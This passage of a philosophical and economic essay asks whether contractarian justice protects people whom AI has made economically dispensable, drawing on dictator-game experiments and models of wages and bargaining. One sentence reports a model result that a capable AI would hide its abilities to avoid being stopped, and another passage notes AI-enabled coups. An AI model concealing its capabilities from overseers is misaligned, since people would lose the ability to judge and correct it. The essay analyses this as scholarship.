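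*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of many such experiments. About 64% of dictators gave something, and the average gift was about 28%. For ultimatum games, a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues put the average offer at 40%. The two averages come from different sets of experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people without a veto get about 70% as much as people with one. That is more than a strict egoist would give, but less than a fair-minded person would give if the veto made no difference to her. About 36% of dictators gave nothing, so a powerless person who depends on one particular dictator may well get nothing.

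Giving also depends on who can see it. Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues found that dictators gave about half as much when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators identify their recipients and learn something about them. The average gift rose to 52%, and about 40% of dictators gave away more than half.

These results are awkward for Barry, because someone who wanted her conduct to *be* justifiable would give just as much in secret. Part of the motive therefore seems to be a wish to *look* justified. But people still gave something in secret, and their generosity towards identified recipients is roughly what one would expect if people find it hard to give less than a fair share to someone they can imagine asking why.

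### When dictators can take

In the standard dictator game, the worst a dictator can do is give nothing. The game therefore leaves out a possibility that matters a great deal to a powerless person, which is that the strong may take what they have. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, added this possibility in an experiment with students at the University of Maryland. Each dictator had $10 and each recipient had $5. In the baseline version, dictators could give up to $5. In another version they could also take $1, and in another they could take up to $5. In a final version they could take up to $5, but everyone had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

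| What dictators could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to recipient | Recipient's average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

If a dictator gives $1 in the baseline version because she prefers a final split of $9 and $6 to one of $10 and $5, she should still give $1 when she can also take money, since both splits are still available. But adding the option to take a single dollar halved the share of dictators who gave anything. When they could take up to $5, the median dictator took $4.50. List thinks that people use the available choices to work out what is expected of them, so giving nothing looks selfish when it is the meanest option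 but quite decent when they could have taken the recipient's money.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that allowing people to take could reverse their generosity. He suspects that much of the giving in these games happens because subjects think they are expected to give. Engel's meta-study had found no significant effect of a taking option, but Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed it in 2014 and found a substantial negative one, while confirming Engel's other main results. The evidence therefore now favours List and Bardsley on this point.

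The version with earned money is more encouraging. Of the 47 dictators, 31 neither gave nor took and only 13 took anything, so most left a defenceless person's earnings alone, although hardly any added to them. Later experiments also suggest that people's dislike of taking is stronger than their liking for giving, since recipients tend to end up with more when the dictator would have to take more from them to reach the same division. This is some comfort to a powerless person who has earned something, but much less to C, who has earned nothing and needs a share of what others produce.

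### A third player who has no say

Experiments with three players come closer to the situation of A, B and C. Güth and van Damme (1993), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, recruited 216 students at Tilburg University. A proposer divided 120 points among herself, a responder with a veto, and a third player who could do nothing. If the responder rejected the division, all three got nothing.

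When the responder could see the whole division, experienced proposers gave him about 40 points and the third player about 10. When the responder could see only his own share, the third player's share fell almost to the minimum of 5. Proposers apparently thought responders might object to harsh treatment of the third player, but Güth and van Damme couldn't attribute a single rejection to the third player's low share.

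In another version, the responder could see only what the third player was getting, and proposers gave the responder even less than the third player. So a veto does little for someone who can't see the terms. Güth and van Damme concluded that proposers did not themselves care about fair results, and that fairness is a norm people follow well only when others can monitor them. The third player's 8% of the points supports a gloomier view than the 28% that dictators give. This may be partly because the proposer had already given up points to satisfy the responder.

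Kagel and Wolfe had each proposer divide $15 among three players, including the proposer, before chance decided which of the other two could reject the division. Proposers gave those two players equal amounts in 71% of 460 offers, and the median offer was $4 each, so the player who turned out to be powerless typically got about 27% of the money. Rawls's veil of ignorance works in a similar way, except that these proposers knew their own role. They had a purely selfish reason to treat the other two equally, since either might get the veto. C gets no such protection, because everybody already knows that he is powerless.

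Kagel and Wolfe also tested whether responders cared how their decisions affected the third player. Across four sessions with 117 people, the third player received $0, $1, $3 or $12 if the responder rejected the offer. In a fifth session, with 21 people, the third player lost $10 after a rejection.

| What a rejection did to the third player | Share of offers rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Left them with $0 | 21% |
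| Gave them $1 | 15% |
| Gave them $3 | 18% |
| Gave them $12 | 22% |
| Cost them $10 | 14% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant once Kagel and Wolfe allowed for the size of the offers, so the lower figure there may not reflect any concern for the third player, though a session with 21 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Some responders who disliked a low offer were still willing to make an innocent person lose $10 to punish the proposer. *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game* reviews earlier experiments and reports that players without a veto mostly receive fairly small amounts.

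This weakens the case for expecting B to protect C. B can punish A for mistreating C, but responders in these games mostly used their power for themselves. People may be more willing to protect others when they have no stake of their own. In games where a bystander can punish a dictator, bystanders have punished the most selfish choice more heavily when dictators could take the recipient's money. In real disputes, though, the people with enough power to help C usually have their own interests to protect.

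### From students to rulers and owners

The experiments are evidence against the simple view that people give nothing to those who can't refuse. But they also give us reason not to rely on this generosity, since it shrank when people could act unseen, when they had the option of taking, and when a more powerful person also wanted a share. We can't infer from these experiments how a ruler treats his subjects or how an owner treats people he no longer needs to employ.

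The stakes were a few dollars. Forsythe and colleagues found the same pattern at $5 and $10, but we can infer almost nothing from that about someone who would have to give up a fortune or a throne. The results could overstate or understate how generous the strong would be. A rich man can keep C alive for a tiny fraction of his wealth, and C has a far stronger reason to ask than a student who will have dinner either way, so people who keep a few dollars from a student might not let a man starve.

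Most of these encounters were also brief and anonymous. A ruler deals with the same population for decades, long enough to become attached to them or to despise them. Unlike participants in an hour-long laboratory session, he also has time to develop beliefs about why they deserve so little.

The students got their power by chance, whereas many rulers and owners competed for theirs. If people who care less about justifying themselves are better at winning such contests, the students will seem kinder than the people who end up in charge. The opposite may be true where power depends on winning other people's trust, and these experiments can't show which effect is larger.

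List also stresses the peculiar position of the experimenter, an authority who hands someone money and then asks whether she would like to share it. He notes that people rarely send anonymous cash to strangers outside the laboratory, although they do help an old lady across the street when the situation makes them feel responsible for her. A dictator in an experiment has to accept the situation as designed, but a ruler can often avoid meeting the people his decisions harm, and can punish anyone who brings them to his attention.

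## Whether AI could remove most people's bargaining power

The dictators in List's experiment could keep or take money without risking their own. Rulers and owners have rarely been so secure, because they have needed large numbers of people to grow food, run factories, pay taxes and carry weapons. Even a landlord who despises his tenants needs them to bring in the harvest. Artificial intelligence (AI) might end this dependence, which might put ordinary adults in C's position.

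A person is dispensable if others need nothing he supplies and fear nothing he can do. AI would make most people dispensable only if it took away both their power to contribute and their power to resist. A docker replaced by a machine can no longer contribute by loading ships, but he may still be able to block the port.

### Wages when machines can do the work

Economists have studied what would happen to wages if AI could do everything that people are paid to do, a capability they often call artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat all work as a collection of small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is not much use without more of the others.

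A small calculation with their production function shows how automation affects wages. Suppose there is one unit of labour, and that a machine is exactly as productive as a unit of labour at any task it can do. Let K be the number of machines and *a* the share of tasks they can do. If one task can't easily make up for another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), output is

Y = 1 / [a²/K + (1 − a)²],

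as long as *a* is no more than K/(K + 1). Above that point, machines and people are interchangeable at the margin, and output is simply K + 1. The wage is what a little more labour would add to output.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 machines | Wage with 9 machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Automation raises wages at first, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, where labour is scarce. Eventually there are more people than those tasks require. Some have to do work that machines also do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to what it costs to use a machine for the same work. Adding machines postpones the fall, but not once machines can do every task.

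Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of the hard ones remain, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, which seems plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite, automation eventually reaches it and wages collapse. They simulate full automation within twenty years and within five. Output grows about ten times faster than in their business-as-usual scenario, and wages collapse in both cases. In another scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation but recover once capital catches up, because some tasks remain hard to automate.

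Wages don't fully measure bargaining power, because workers who can act together keep a great deal of it after their wages collapse. They lose it when machines take over the last essential tasks. With 3 machines and 75% of tasks automated, the wage has fallen back to 1, but a strike by all the workers would leave the other 25% of tasks undone and cut output from 4 to 0. Once machines can do every task, the same strike would cut output only from 4 to 3, or from 100 to 99 if there were 99 machines.

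### Well paid but not missed

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains why these last tasks matter so much. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Food production, energy and national security are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary. He assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. It then becomes worthwhile to automate all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of the supplementary work.

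Under these assumptions, nobody earns more than the value of the compute that could replace them. If reproducing an accountant's day of work takes 200 units of compute, and each unit could produce $1 of output elsewhere, no employer will pay her more than $200 a day. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because using the compute for accounting means giving up that other output, but it doesn't rise with the rest of the economy either. If replacing every worker would take as much compute as the economy has, wages can be at most half of all income. If the economy has 99 times that much, they can be at most 1%, even though nobody's pay has fallen.

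Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn more than they did before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving people into it would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. Restrepo assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the people in the zone also need land and energy, they have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both, which may be true of energy but is harder to believe of farmland.

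His own estimates suggest that the economy has a long way to go. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ or more, so eight billion brains would have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all the computers. But this comparison may be too reassuring, because a machine might need much less computation than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". The workers he describes still contribute a little, since each one saves some compute. But if they all left, the economy would lose only what it paid them, a tiny share of its output. They could earn more than their parents did and still have almost no collective power to demand anything.

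### Will people always have something to sell?

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks people might still have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth only $200. But the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for medicine would waste $1,000, and it makes more sense to leave the patient to the human doctor. Smith thinks there will always be work like this for humans because compute will always be limited, and that a society enriched by AI could pay well for it.

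Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles appeared, but it didn't save them, because stables took up valuable urban land and horses needed people to look after them. Smith accepts that something similar could happen to people if AI competes with them for energy. When he republished the essay two years later, he stressed that his argument works only if AI faces limits that people don't, and he supported laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. He also thinks governments would step in before people starved, which is reasonable as long as governments still need their people's support.

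Restrepo objects that comparative advantage doesn't protect bottleneck work. Suppose AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine. Engineering would keep expanding as compute grew, while the number of doctors would limit medicine. Medical appointments would become so valuable compared with engineering that moving some compute into medicine would be worthwhile. He adds that Ricardo's theory of trade, from which comparative advantage comes, never implied that both countries must specialise. A very large country can produce both goods and set their prices, and AI would be in that country's position.

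The two also disagree about the value of compute. Smith expects it to rise without limit as AI makes society richer, which would keep the human doctor's fee rising too, while in Restrepo's model it settles at a fixed level. Restrepo has the stronger case on essential work, because Smith doesn't explain why the best remaining use for compute should keep getting more valuable as the supply of compute grows. Smith is right that people who are worse than AI at everything can still be worth employing, but that doesn't guarantee them a living wage.

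People may also want some work done by a human. Chess remains popular although computers play it better than any person, and many people would want a human judge to decide their case even if a machine made fewer mistakes. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs". In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do every job.

Restrepo doubts that preferences for human work are as firm as they look. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. These preferences are probably safest where people are paying for the human effort itself, as in sport. But customers also need money. If most income goes to people who own compute, the demand for human singers and waiters depends on how many the owners want to employ, and each singer competes with all the others.

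### What has happened so far

The evidence so far does not show that most workers have become dispensable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for more than a century. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had declined relative to other workers, while employment of older workers was stable or growing.

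More companies are using AI than before, but that does not mean they can do without people. Earlier waves of automation did not make workers poorer overall. Smith points out that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, and suggests this may be because people kept inventing new kinds of work.

These figures are good evidence that employers still need most of their workers, but weak evidence about whether they always will. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before they collapse, so we would expect a healthy labour market at first even if employers later stop needing most of their workers.

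### Rulers who need fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. A company has to offer people jobs they will accept and products they can afford, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people educated, healthy and at work. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, that reason would disappear, and Kulveit and colleagues think the government would also have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented.

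They distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials.

Countries that live off natural resources are the closest real comparison. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) cites research by the political scientist Michael Ross suggesting that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Norway is an exception. It has a great deal of oil and an accountable government, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

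Even a ruler with unlimited oil money needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. Soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and clerks can lose files or warn people who are about to be arrested. Someone planning a coup has to recruit many people, any of whom might betray the plan. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group could seize or keep power without anyone else's cooperation. This possibility is the main concern of research on AI-enabled coups.

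Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would remove both a way people contribute and a way they can resist. AI would also make other kinds of resistance harder. Hobbes thought the weakest man could kill the strongest by a secret plot, but plots would rarely stay secret from a ruler whose machines read every message. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise. They point out that even the worst regimes in history relied on human beings, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A regime that relied on machines might survive without meeting those needs.

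Resistance may remain possible. Machines need electricity, chips and repairs, and as long as people provide these, they can withhold or sabotage them. Cheap AI could also make small groups of rebels more dangerous. A ruler who replaces his army with machines has to be sure that they will obey him, which is far from certain. There is also much less evidence about resistance than about jobs, because nobody has yet governed a country without human soldiers and officials. The argument that resistance would become impossible therefore depends mostly on reasoning about incentives.

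### How much leverage is enough?

Mohseni offers a simple model of how much power the weaker side needs. He is mainly interested in bargaining between humans and AI systems with goals of their own, but he says the model also applies if AI remains a tool. The stronger side is then the people who control AI, and the weaker side is everyone else.

The two sides divide one unit of resources. The weak get a share *x* and the strong get the rest. Three numbers determine whether the weak can do well without anyone caring about them:

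- θ (theta) is the independence of the strong, meaning the fraction of their full productivity that they would keep without the weak. Their dependence is therefore 1 − θ.
- γ (gamma) is the cost that the weak can impose if there is no agreement, as a fraction of what the strong could produce at full productivity with all the resources.
- *x*ₕ is the share that the weak need to be as well off as they were before AI.

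Let κ be what the strong could produce with all the resources and the full cooperation of the weak. If they agree to give up a share *x*, they produce κ(1 − x). If there is no agreement, they produce κθ on their own and lose κγ to resistance. They prefer the agreement when

κ(1 − x) > κθ − κγ,

which simplifies to

x < 1 − θ + γ.

The weak need more than *x*ₕ to be better off than before AI, so a good enough agreement is possible only if

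xₕ < 1 − θ + γ.

The share the weak need has to be smaller than the dependence of the strong plus the damage the weak can do. The strong give up resources only to keep the weak working or to keep them from causing damage. The AI's capability, κ, cancels out, so it matters only if it changes how independent or vulnerable the strong are.

Suppose the weak need a share of 0.2, and that this is also enough to keep them productive.

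| Independence of the strong (θ) | Largest share they would give up if the weak could do no damage | Damage the weak must be able to threaten (γ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | More than 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | More than 0.2 |

At 0.7, usefulness alone gives the weak enough leverage. At 0.9, the strong still gain something from their help, but this gives the weak only half the leverage they need. Once the strong are fully independent, the weak's only leverage is their power to do damage. Mohseni doesn't count an arrangement that rests only on that power as mutually beneficial, because the strong would be better off if the weak didn't exist.

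The weak may find it harder to threaten enough damage as the strong get richer. A riot that destroys 20 is a serious loss to someone who produces 100, but a small one to someone who produces 10,000. Mohseni assumes that γ will fall in this way. That seems right for riots but less clear for sabotage, because if the weak could shut down the power supply to the data centres, the damage would grow along with the output.

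Enough leverage makes a good agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, the welfare of the weak before AI is 0.63. Suppose it would fall by half, to 0.32, if bargaining failed. If the strong could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they would offer barely more than 0.32, even if they could produce nothing without the weak. The weak would accept because refusing would be no better.

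Mohseni ran the model with many combinations of numbers. A good enough agreement existed in 62.3% of cases, but parties who did not care about each other at all reached one in only 36.8%. He notes that these percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

### Workers who can replace one another

The strong might depend completely on human work and still not depend on any particular person. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the strong need, competition drives each group's reward down to what it would get with no agreement.

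Suppose the data centres need one team of technicians and five teams could do the job. Each team had 10 before AI and would now have 3 without the job. If one team asks for 8, another will offer to work for 7, and so on down to 3. The owners can't run the data centres without technicians, but all five teams end up worse off than before AI. If the teams formed a union and refused to undercut one another, they could demand much more.

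So workers' collective ability to halt the economy, as in the strike example, helps them only if they can organise, and a few people may keep their bargaining power long after most have lost theirs. Mohseni calculates an example in which 5% of the population controls something AI depends on, such as the supply of chips. This elite stays better off than before AI, even if no one cares about it, until θ reaches about 0.92. The rest of the population already needs a great deal of care from the other side when θ is 0.5.

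The gap comes from his assumptions that the rest of the population has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict. If the rest had the same bargaining power and risk of loss as the elite, they would need no care at θ = 0.5. But the assumptions are reasonable, since ordinary workers are easier to replace than the owners of a chip factory. The example also shows that a country's people could be richer on average than before AI while most of them were poorer.

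### Promises made before power shifts

People who see that they are about to lose their leverage could use it now to get a promise of good treatment later. But the strong may have no reason to keep the promise once they no longer need anyone, like the neighbour who outgrew the equal division of the pasture.

Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, the weak can preserve the present terms by stopping the development of more independent AI. If they let development continue, the two sides bargain again with their new strengths.

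Suppose the strong and the weak each get 30 now. If development continues, the total will grow to 600, but the strong will then need to give the weak only 10, so the weak stop development. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the weak 50 and the strong 550. The strong may offer this deal sincerely, but the weak can't rely on it, because the strong will be able to go back on it later. If something could bind the strong to give the weak 50, the weak would let development continue.

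Mohseni concludes that people should set up binding commitments while they can still stop the transition. If the weak wait, they will have less power to negotiate those commitments and will get worse terms. He also points out that any such commitment has to bind a party that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. Giving the public shares in AI companies, for example, would provide an income only as long as courts and governments protected the shares. Norway is encouraging because its institutions survived a change in what the state depended on, but the state still needed its citizens throughout that change.

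The weak also have to know when to act. In another of Mohseni's results, humans would stop a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was, so such an AI hides its abilities if that is easy enough, whether or not it means any harm. The people who control AI could have the same motive. A company that expected the public to intervene once AI could replace its workers would have good reason to exaggerate how much it still needed them.

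### What the model assumes

Mohseni assumes that the strong will become more independent and harder to hurt as AI improves, and proves what follows from that. He accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the strong might never stop depending on them. Most of his results also treat each side as a single bargainer, though real owners of AI compete with one another. He shows that competition among the strong can raise what the weak get, but only up to the value of what the weak contribute. If the strong gain nothing from anyone's help, adding more competitors doesn't create demand for that help.

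Mohseni answers several objections to his pessimism. One is that some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, such as the one between our cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. He replies that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it acquired a substitute for what they did.

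Another objection is that AI could make the economy so large that supporting everyone would take only a tiny fraction of it. Mohseni agrees that this would make people cheap to support, but says it wouldn't give the strong a reason to support them if they didn't care. He is right, but this matters less if the strong are human owners than if they are an indifferent machine. Most people care a little about others, and a little may be enough when the cost is small. Mohseni's more alarming claim is that the strong would need to care almost perfectly, but this holds only if their goals can always use more resources. Some people have such goals, and competition between companies or armies can make others behave as if they did.

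The strong might also leave the weak alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then be no worse off than before AI, even with no bargaining power. But the strong could harm the weak without attacking them, by buying up the land and energy they need.

He thinks laws can protect the weak as long as the strong would lose too much by breaking them. Once that is no longer true, the protection depends on who enforces the laws and whether the enforcers care about the weak. This also applies to Smith's proposed limits on data centres. They would be easiest to pass while governments still needed workers' taxes and votes. Once governments stopped needing them, the limits would depend on enforcers who stayed loyal to the public.

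Mohseni compares people's welfare with what it was before AI existed, whereas Gauthier compares it with what they would have without an agreement (the non-agreement point). Gauthier also leaves out coerced gains, while Mohseni's model lets each side profit from its ability to harm the other. Someone whose welfare was 0.63 before AI and would be 0.32 without a deal gains by accepting 0.4, but is still much worse off than before AI.

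People can therefore fail Mohseni's test without being dispensable. If θ is 0.9 and the weak can do no damage, the strong still have a selfish reason to give them as much as 0.1, which is half of what they need. The weak would lose all bargaining power only if θ reached 1 and γ fell to 0.

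## Whether the theory would permit excluding people AI has made dispensable

Suppose AI has taken away most people's bargaining power completely. A few owners control AI systems that do all the work they want done and guard everything they have. One of their neighbours used to drive a bus. She is healthy and would like to work, and she owns a house and a small field, but the owners need nothing from her and fear nothing she could do. A contractarian might then argue:

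1. Only people who can help or hurt us have claims of justice on us.
2. The driver can neither help nor hurt the owners.
3. So she has no claims of justice on the owners.
4. So justice permits the owners to exclude her.

Excluding someone could mean withholding benefits, so that she gets no part of what the owners' machines produce. It could also mean taking what she has, for instance by building a data centre on her field. She can still grow food if the owners only withhold benefits, but she may have no way to live if they take the field.

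### From having no power to having no claims

In *The Morality of Inclusion*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan (1993) distinguishes two versions of the idea that claims of justice come from what people can do for or to one another. In the negative version, which he finds in Epicurus, people have claims because they can harm us. Epicurus held that nothing is just or unjust towards creatures that could not make a contract not to harm one another. In Gauthier's positive version, people have claims because they are, or could be, partners in a scheme that benefits everyone in it.

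The argument supports both withholding an income from the driver and taking her field only because she can no longer contribute or resist. If she could still cut off the data centre's electricity, the owners would have a reason to leave her field alone, but not to pay her an income.

The conclusion also concerns only her claims on the owners. She may be very useful to her neighbours, who can grow food while she mends their roofs, and they would owe one another justice just as A and B do. Buchanan reads Hobbes as requiring people to include only those they need for safety and a comfortable life, so the owners could leave everyone else to form their own society. That society might be no poorer than the one its members had before AI, as long as they kept enough land and tools.

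The weakest step in the argument is from "no claims" to "permits". If an act falls outside a theory's scope, the theory neither forbids nor permits it. On Stark's reading, contractarianism doesn't forbid the owners from taking the driver's field, but it also doesn't forbid her from taking food from their warehouse. So the argument shows at most that excluding her would not be unjust, not that the owners have a right to do it.

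Even that weaker conclusion is alarming, and a contractarian has several ways to resist it.

### Gains made by worsening others

Gauthier's Lockean proviso forbids people to better their own situation by worsening someone else's. It is disputed whether the proviso protects people who will never be partners. If it does, it forbids the owners to seize the driver's field, but it is less clear whether the proviso entitles her to any income.

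Suppose a bus driver earned 30 a year until the owners introduced driverless buses, and can now earn only 10. Gauthier compares her situation with what it would have been without the owners. She would still have had 30, so they seem to owe her 20 a year. But by the same reasoning, a new baker would owe the old baker for every customer he took from him. Gauthier would hardly accept that, since he calls the perfectly competitive market a morally free zone. He also allows people to worsen someone else's position if they could not otherwise avoid worsening their own. An owner could say that he would have gone out of business if he had kept paying drivers while his rivals automated.

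If market competition doesn't break the proviso, the owners may not need to seize the field. They can wait until the driver has to sell it to buy food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism notes a fine line between coercing people with violence and getting them to accept bad terms because they fear destitution.

The proviso does give a claim to the driver's daughter, who is born after the owners have bought all the land. Gauthier allows exclusive ownership of land only if it leaves everyone at least as well off as common use did. The owners would therefore owe the daughter at least the living she could have made on common land, whether or not she was useful to them. But this claim is small, and it wouldn't grow if the owners became richer.

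It is harder to explain why the owners should obey the proviso. Buchanan calls it an "ad hoc and thoroughly unmotivated addition" to Gauthier's theory. He thinks it is there to soften a harsh theory with ordinary moral judgements, which the theory was supposed to do without. Gauthier defends the proviso by arguing that victims won't keep coerced bargains, but here the owners don't need the driver to keep any bargain. So taking her field would violate the proviso, but a self-interested owner can ignore it.

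### Promises made before the power shifted

The driver would be better off if she and her colleagues had made an agreement while the owners still needed them. Suppose they made the deal from the earlier example, in which each side had 30 and the weak let AI development continue in return for 50 out of a future total of 600. An owner who was a constrained maximizer would hand over the 50 even once he could keep all 600.

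An owner may have had a good selfish reason to be this kind of person. If the drivers trusted him, he could expect 550 instead of 30, a gain of 520. A liar whom they trusted would gain 570. Let p be the chance that the drivers trust a sincere owner and q the chance that they trust a liar. Sincerity pays when

520p > 570q,

which means that p/q has to exceed about 1.1. If the drivers trust a sincere owner 90% of the time, sincerity pays as long as they trust a liar less than 82% of the time. Drivers who are only slightly better than useless at judging character would be good enough, because being trusted is worth so much more than the extra gain from cheating.

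This defence fits Gauthier's theory best, and it could protect both the driver's income and her field if the agreement covered both. But it requires the owner's disposition to last. As Koons points out, Gauthier's strategy assumes that people can change how they make decisions. Someone who can make himself trustworthy when it benefits him may also be able to stop when it no longer does. The drivers have to judge what the owner will be like after decades in which nobody could punish him. They also have to consider whoever buys or inherits his AI systems, since that person promised them nothing.

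The owner might also argue that the agreement was never fair. Gauthier's bargainers may refuse to cooperate, but they may not gain from threats to make others worse off. An agreement the drivers won by striking would therefore count, but not one they won by threatening to burn down data centres. A legal ban on automation is hard to classify, because voters who pass one are withholding their consent but are also stopping the owners from using their own machines.

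Buchanan also suggests that long cooperation can create legitimate expectations without an explicit promise, so that neither side may end it suddenly without compensation or some arrangement to reduce the harm. A driver with thirty years' service would then have a good claim to notice and a payment. The payment would not support her forever, though, and a daughter who had never driven a bus would have no such claim. This obligation also rests on legitimate expectations rather than self-interest, so Gauthier would need another argument for it.

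### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

People might also agree to share because they don't yet know who will control AI. This uncertainty is real, so a contractarian can appeal to it without borrowing Rawls's veil of ignorance.

Suppose ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of ending up with 1,000, and the other nine will get nothing. The value of money to each of them is the square root of the amount, so that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. Without an agreement, each can expect

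0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.16.

If they agree to share, each is certain to get 100, which is worth √100 = 10. All ten therefore have a selfish reason to agree.

Once somebody wins, however, keeping all the money is worth √1,000, or about 31.6, to him, while the share he would have left after paying the others is worth only 10. The agreement was worth making because he didn't know he would win. The nine losers can offer him nothing for keeping his word, so the agreement again depends on his being a constrained maximizer, or on somebody who can force him to pay.

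The ten could try to solve this by signing over nine tenths of any future winnings to a common fund before the race ends. That would help as long as the courts were still stronger than the winner.

They also have to agree early. If one person's chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth p√1,000 to him, and he would accept a certain payment of 1,000p² instead. As his chance improves, he demands more:

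| One person's chance of winning | Least he would accept | Left for each of the other nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 110 |
| 40% | 160 | 93 |
| 70% | 490 | 57 |
| 90% | 810 | 21 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

A deal is still possible when he has a 90% chance, but the others have much less to gain from it. The example also assumes that extra money matters less the more someone has. If someone has a goal that can always use more resources, and values the last unit as much as the first, the gamble is worth as much to him as a guaranteed 100, and he has no reason to share.

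The biggest weakness of this defence is that it includes only people who have a chance of winning. Admitting an eleventh person who has no chance would reduce each share to 91, worth about 9.5 instead of 10, so the ten do better to refuse her. She is like the person disabled from birth who wants to join an insurance scheme for the healthy. A few founders and heads of state might insure one another, but a bus driver has practically no chance of gaining control of advanced AI.

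### Living on what one owns

The driver may have no work to sell, but she has a field. If she also had shares in the companies that make the machines, she could live on the dividends. Mohseni discusses a proposal of this kind by the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks humans could live on income from their property, under a law that all parties accept. Gauthier's theory lets people bring their property to the bargain, so an owner of capital can contribute without working, and on this view the driver was never really dispensable.

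This is a good reply for people who own enough, but many people own almost nothing. It also assumes that nobody can take the owners' property. Skilled workers have some protection from theft because it is hard to make people work well against their will. Land lacks that protection, since a field yields the same crop whoever holds it.

Suppose an owner pays 8 a year to rent the driver's field, and seizing it would cost him 50 in guards and legal trouble. The saved rent would cover that cost in just over six years. If AI guards reduce the cost to 4, it would take six months. Mohseni's point that laws protect the weak only while the strong would lose too much by breaking them therefore applies to property rights too.

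The owners need secure property among themselves, and they might keep one law for everyone because it is simple and familiar. If one owner seized small fields, the others might also fear being next. But the owners could write a law that protected only large holdings. This defence shows that a person who can't work may still have claims, but not that those claims would survive once she couldn't defend what she owns.

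### Owners who care

Real owners might care about the driver, or about somebody like her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Hubin objected in 1991 to Gauthier's assumption that bargainers take no interest in one another. Actual people do, so they may be unwilling to comply with a bargain designed for people who don't. A contractarian could therefore take the owners' concern for others into account in the bargain.

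Lawrence Becker thinks that even a "tough crowd" of selfish bargainers would provide for disabled people, because they would recognise that they and their loved ones have needs and weaknesses too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) doubts that a tough crowd would be so careful. This doubt applies more strongly to owners who can buy the best care for everyone they love without supporting anyone else.

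How much the owners would have to care depends on what they want. In Mohseni's model, a controller of AI gives a weight of α to other people's welfare and 1 − α to his own output. As before, κ is what he could produce with all the resources and *x*ₕ is the share that other people need. Let b be their welfare when they get that share. Giving them this share costs him κ*x*ₕ of output, so he prefers it to giving them nothing only if

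αb ≥ (1 − α)κxₕ,

which means that

α ≥ κxₕ / (κxₕ + b).

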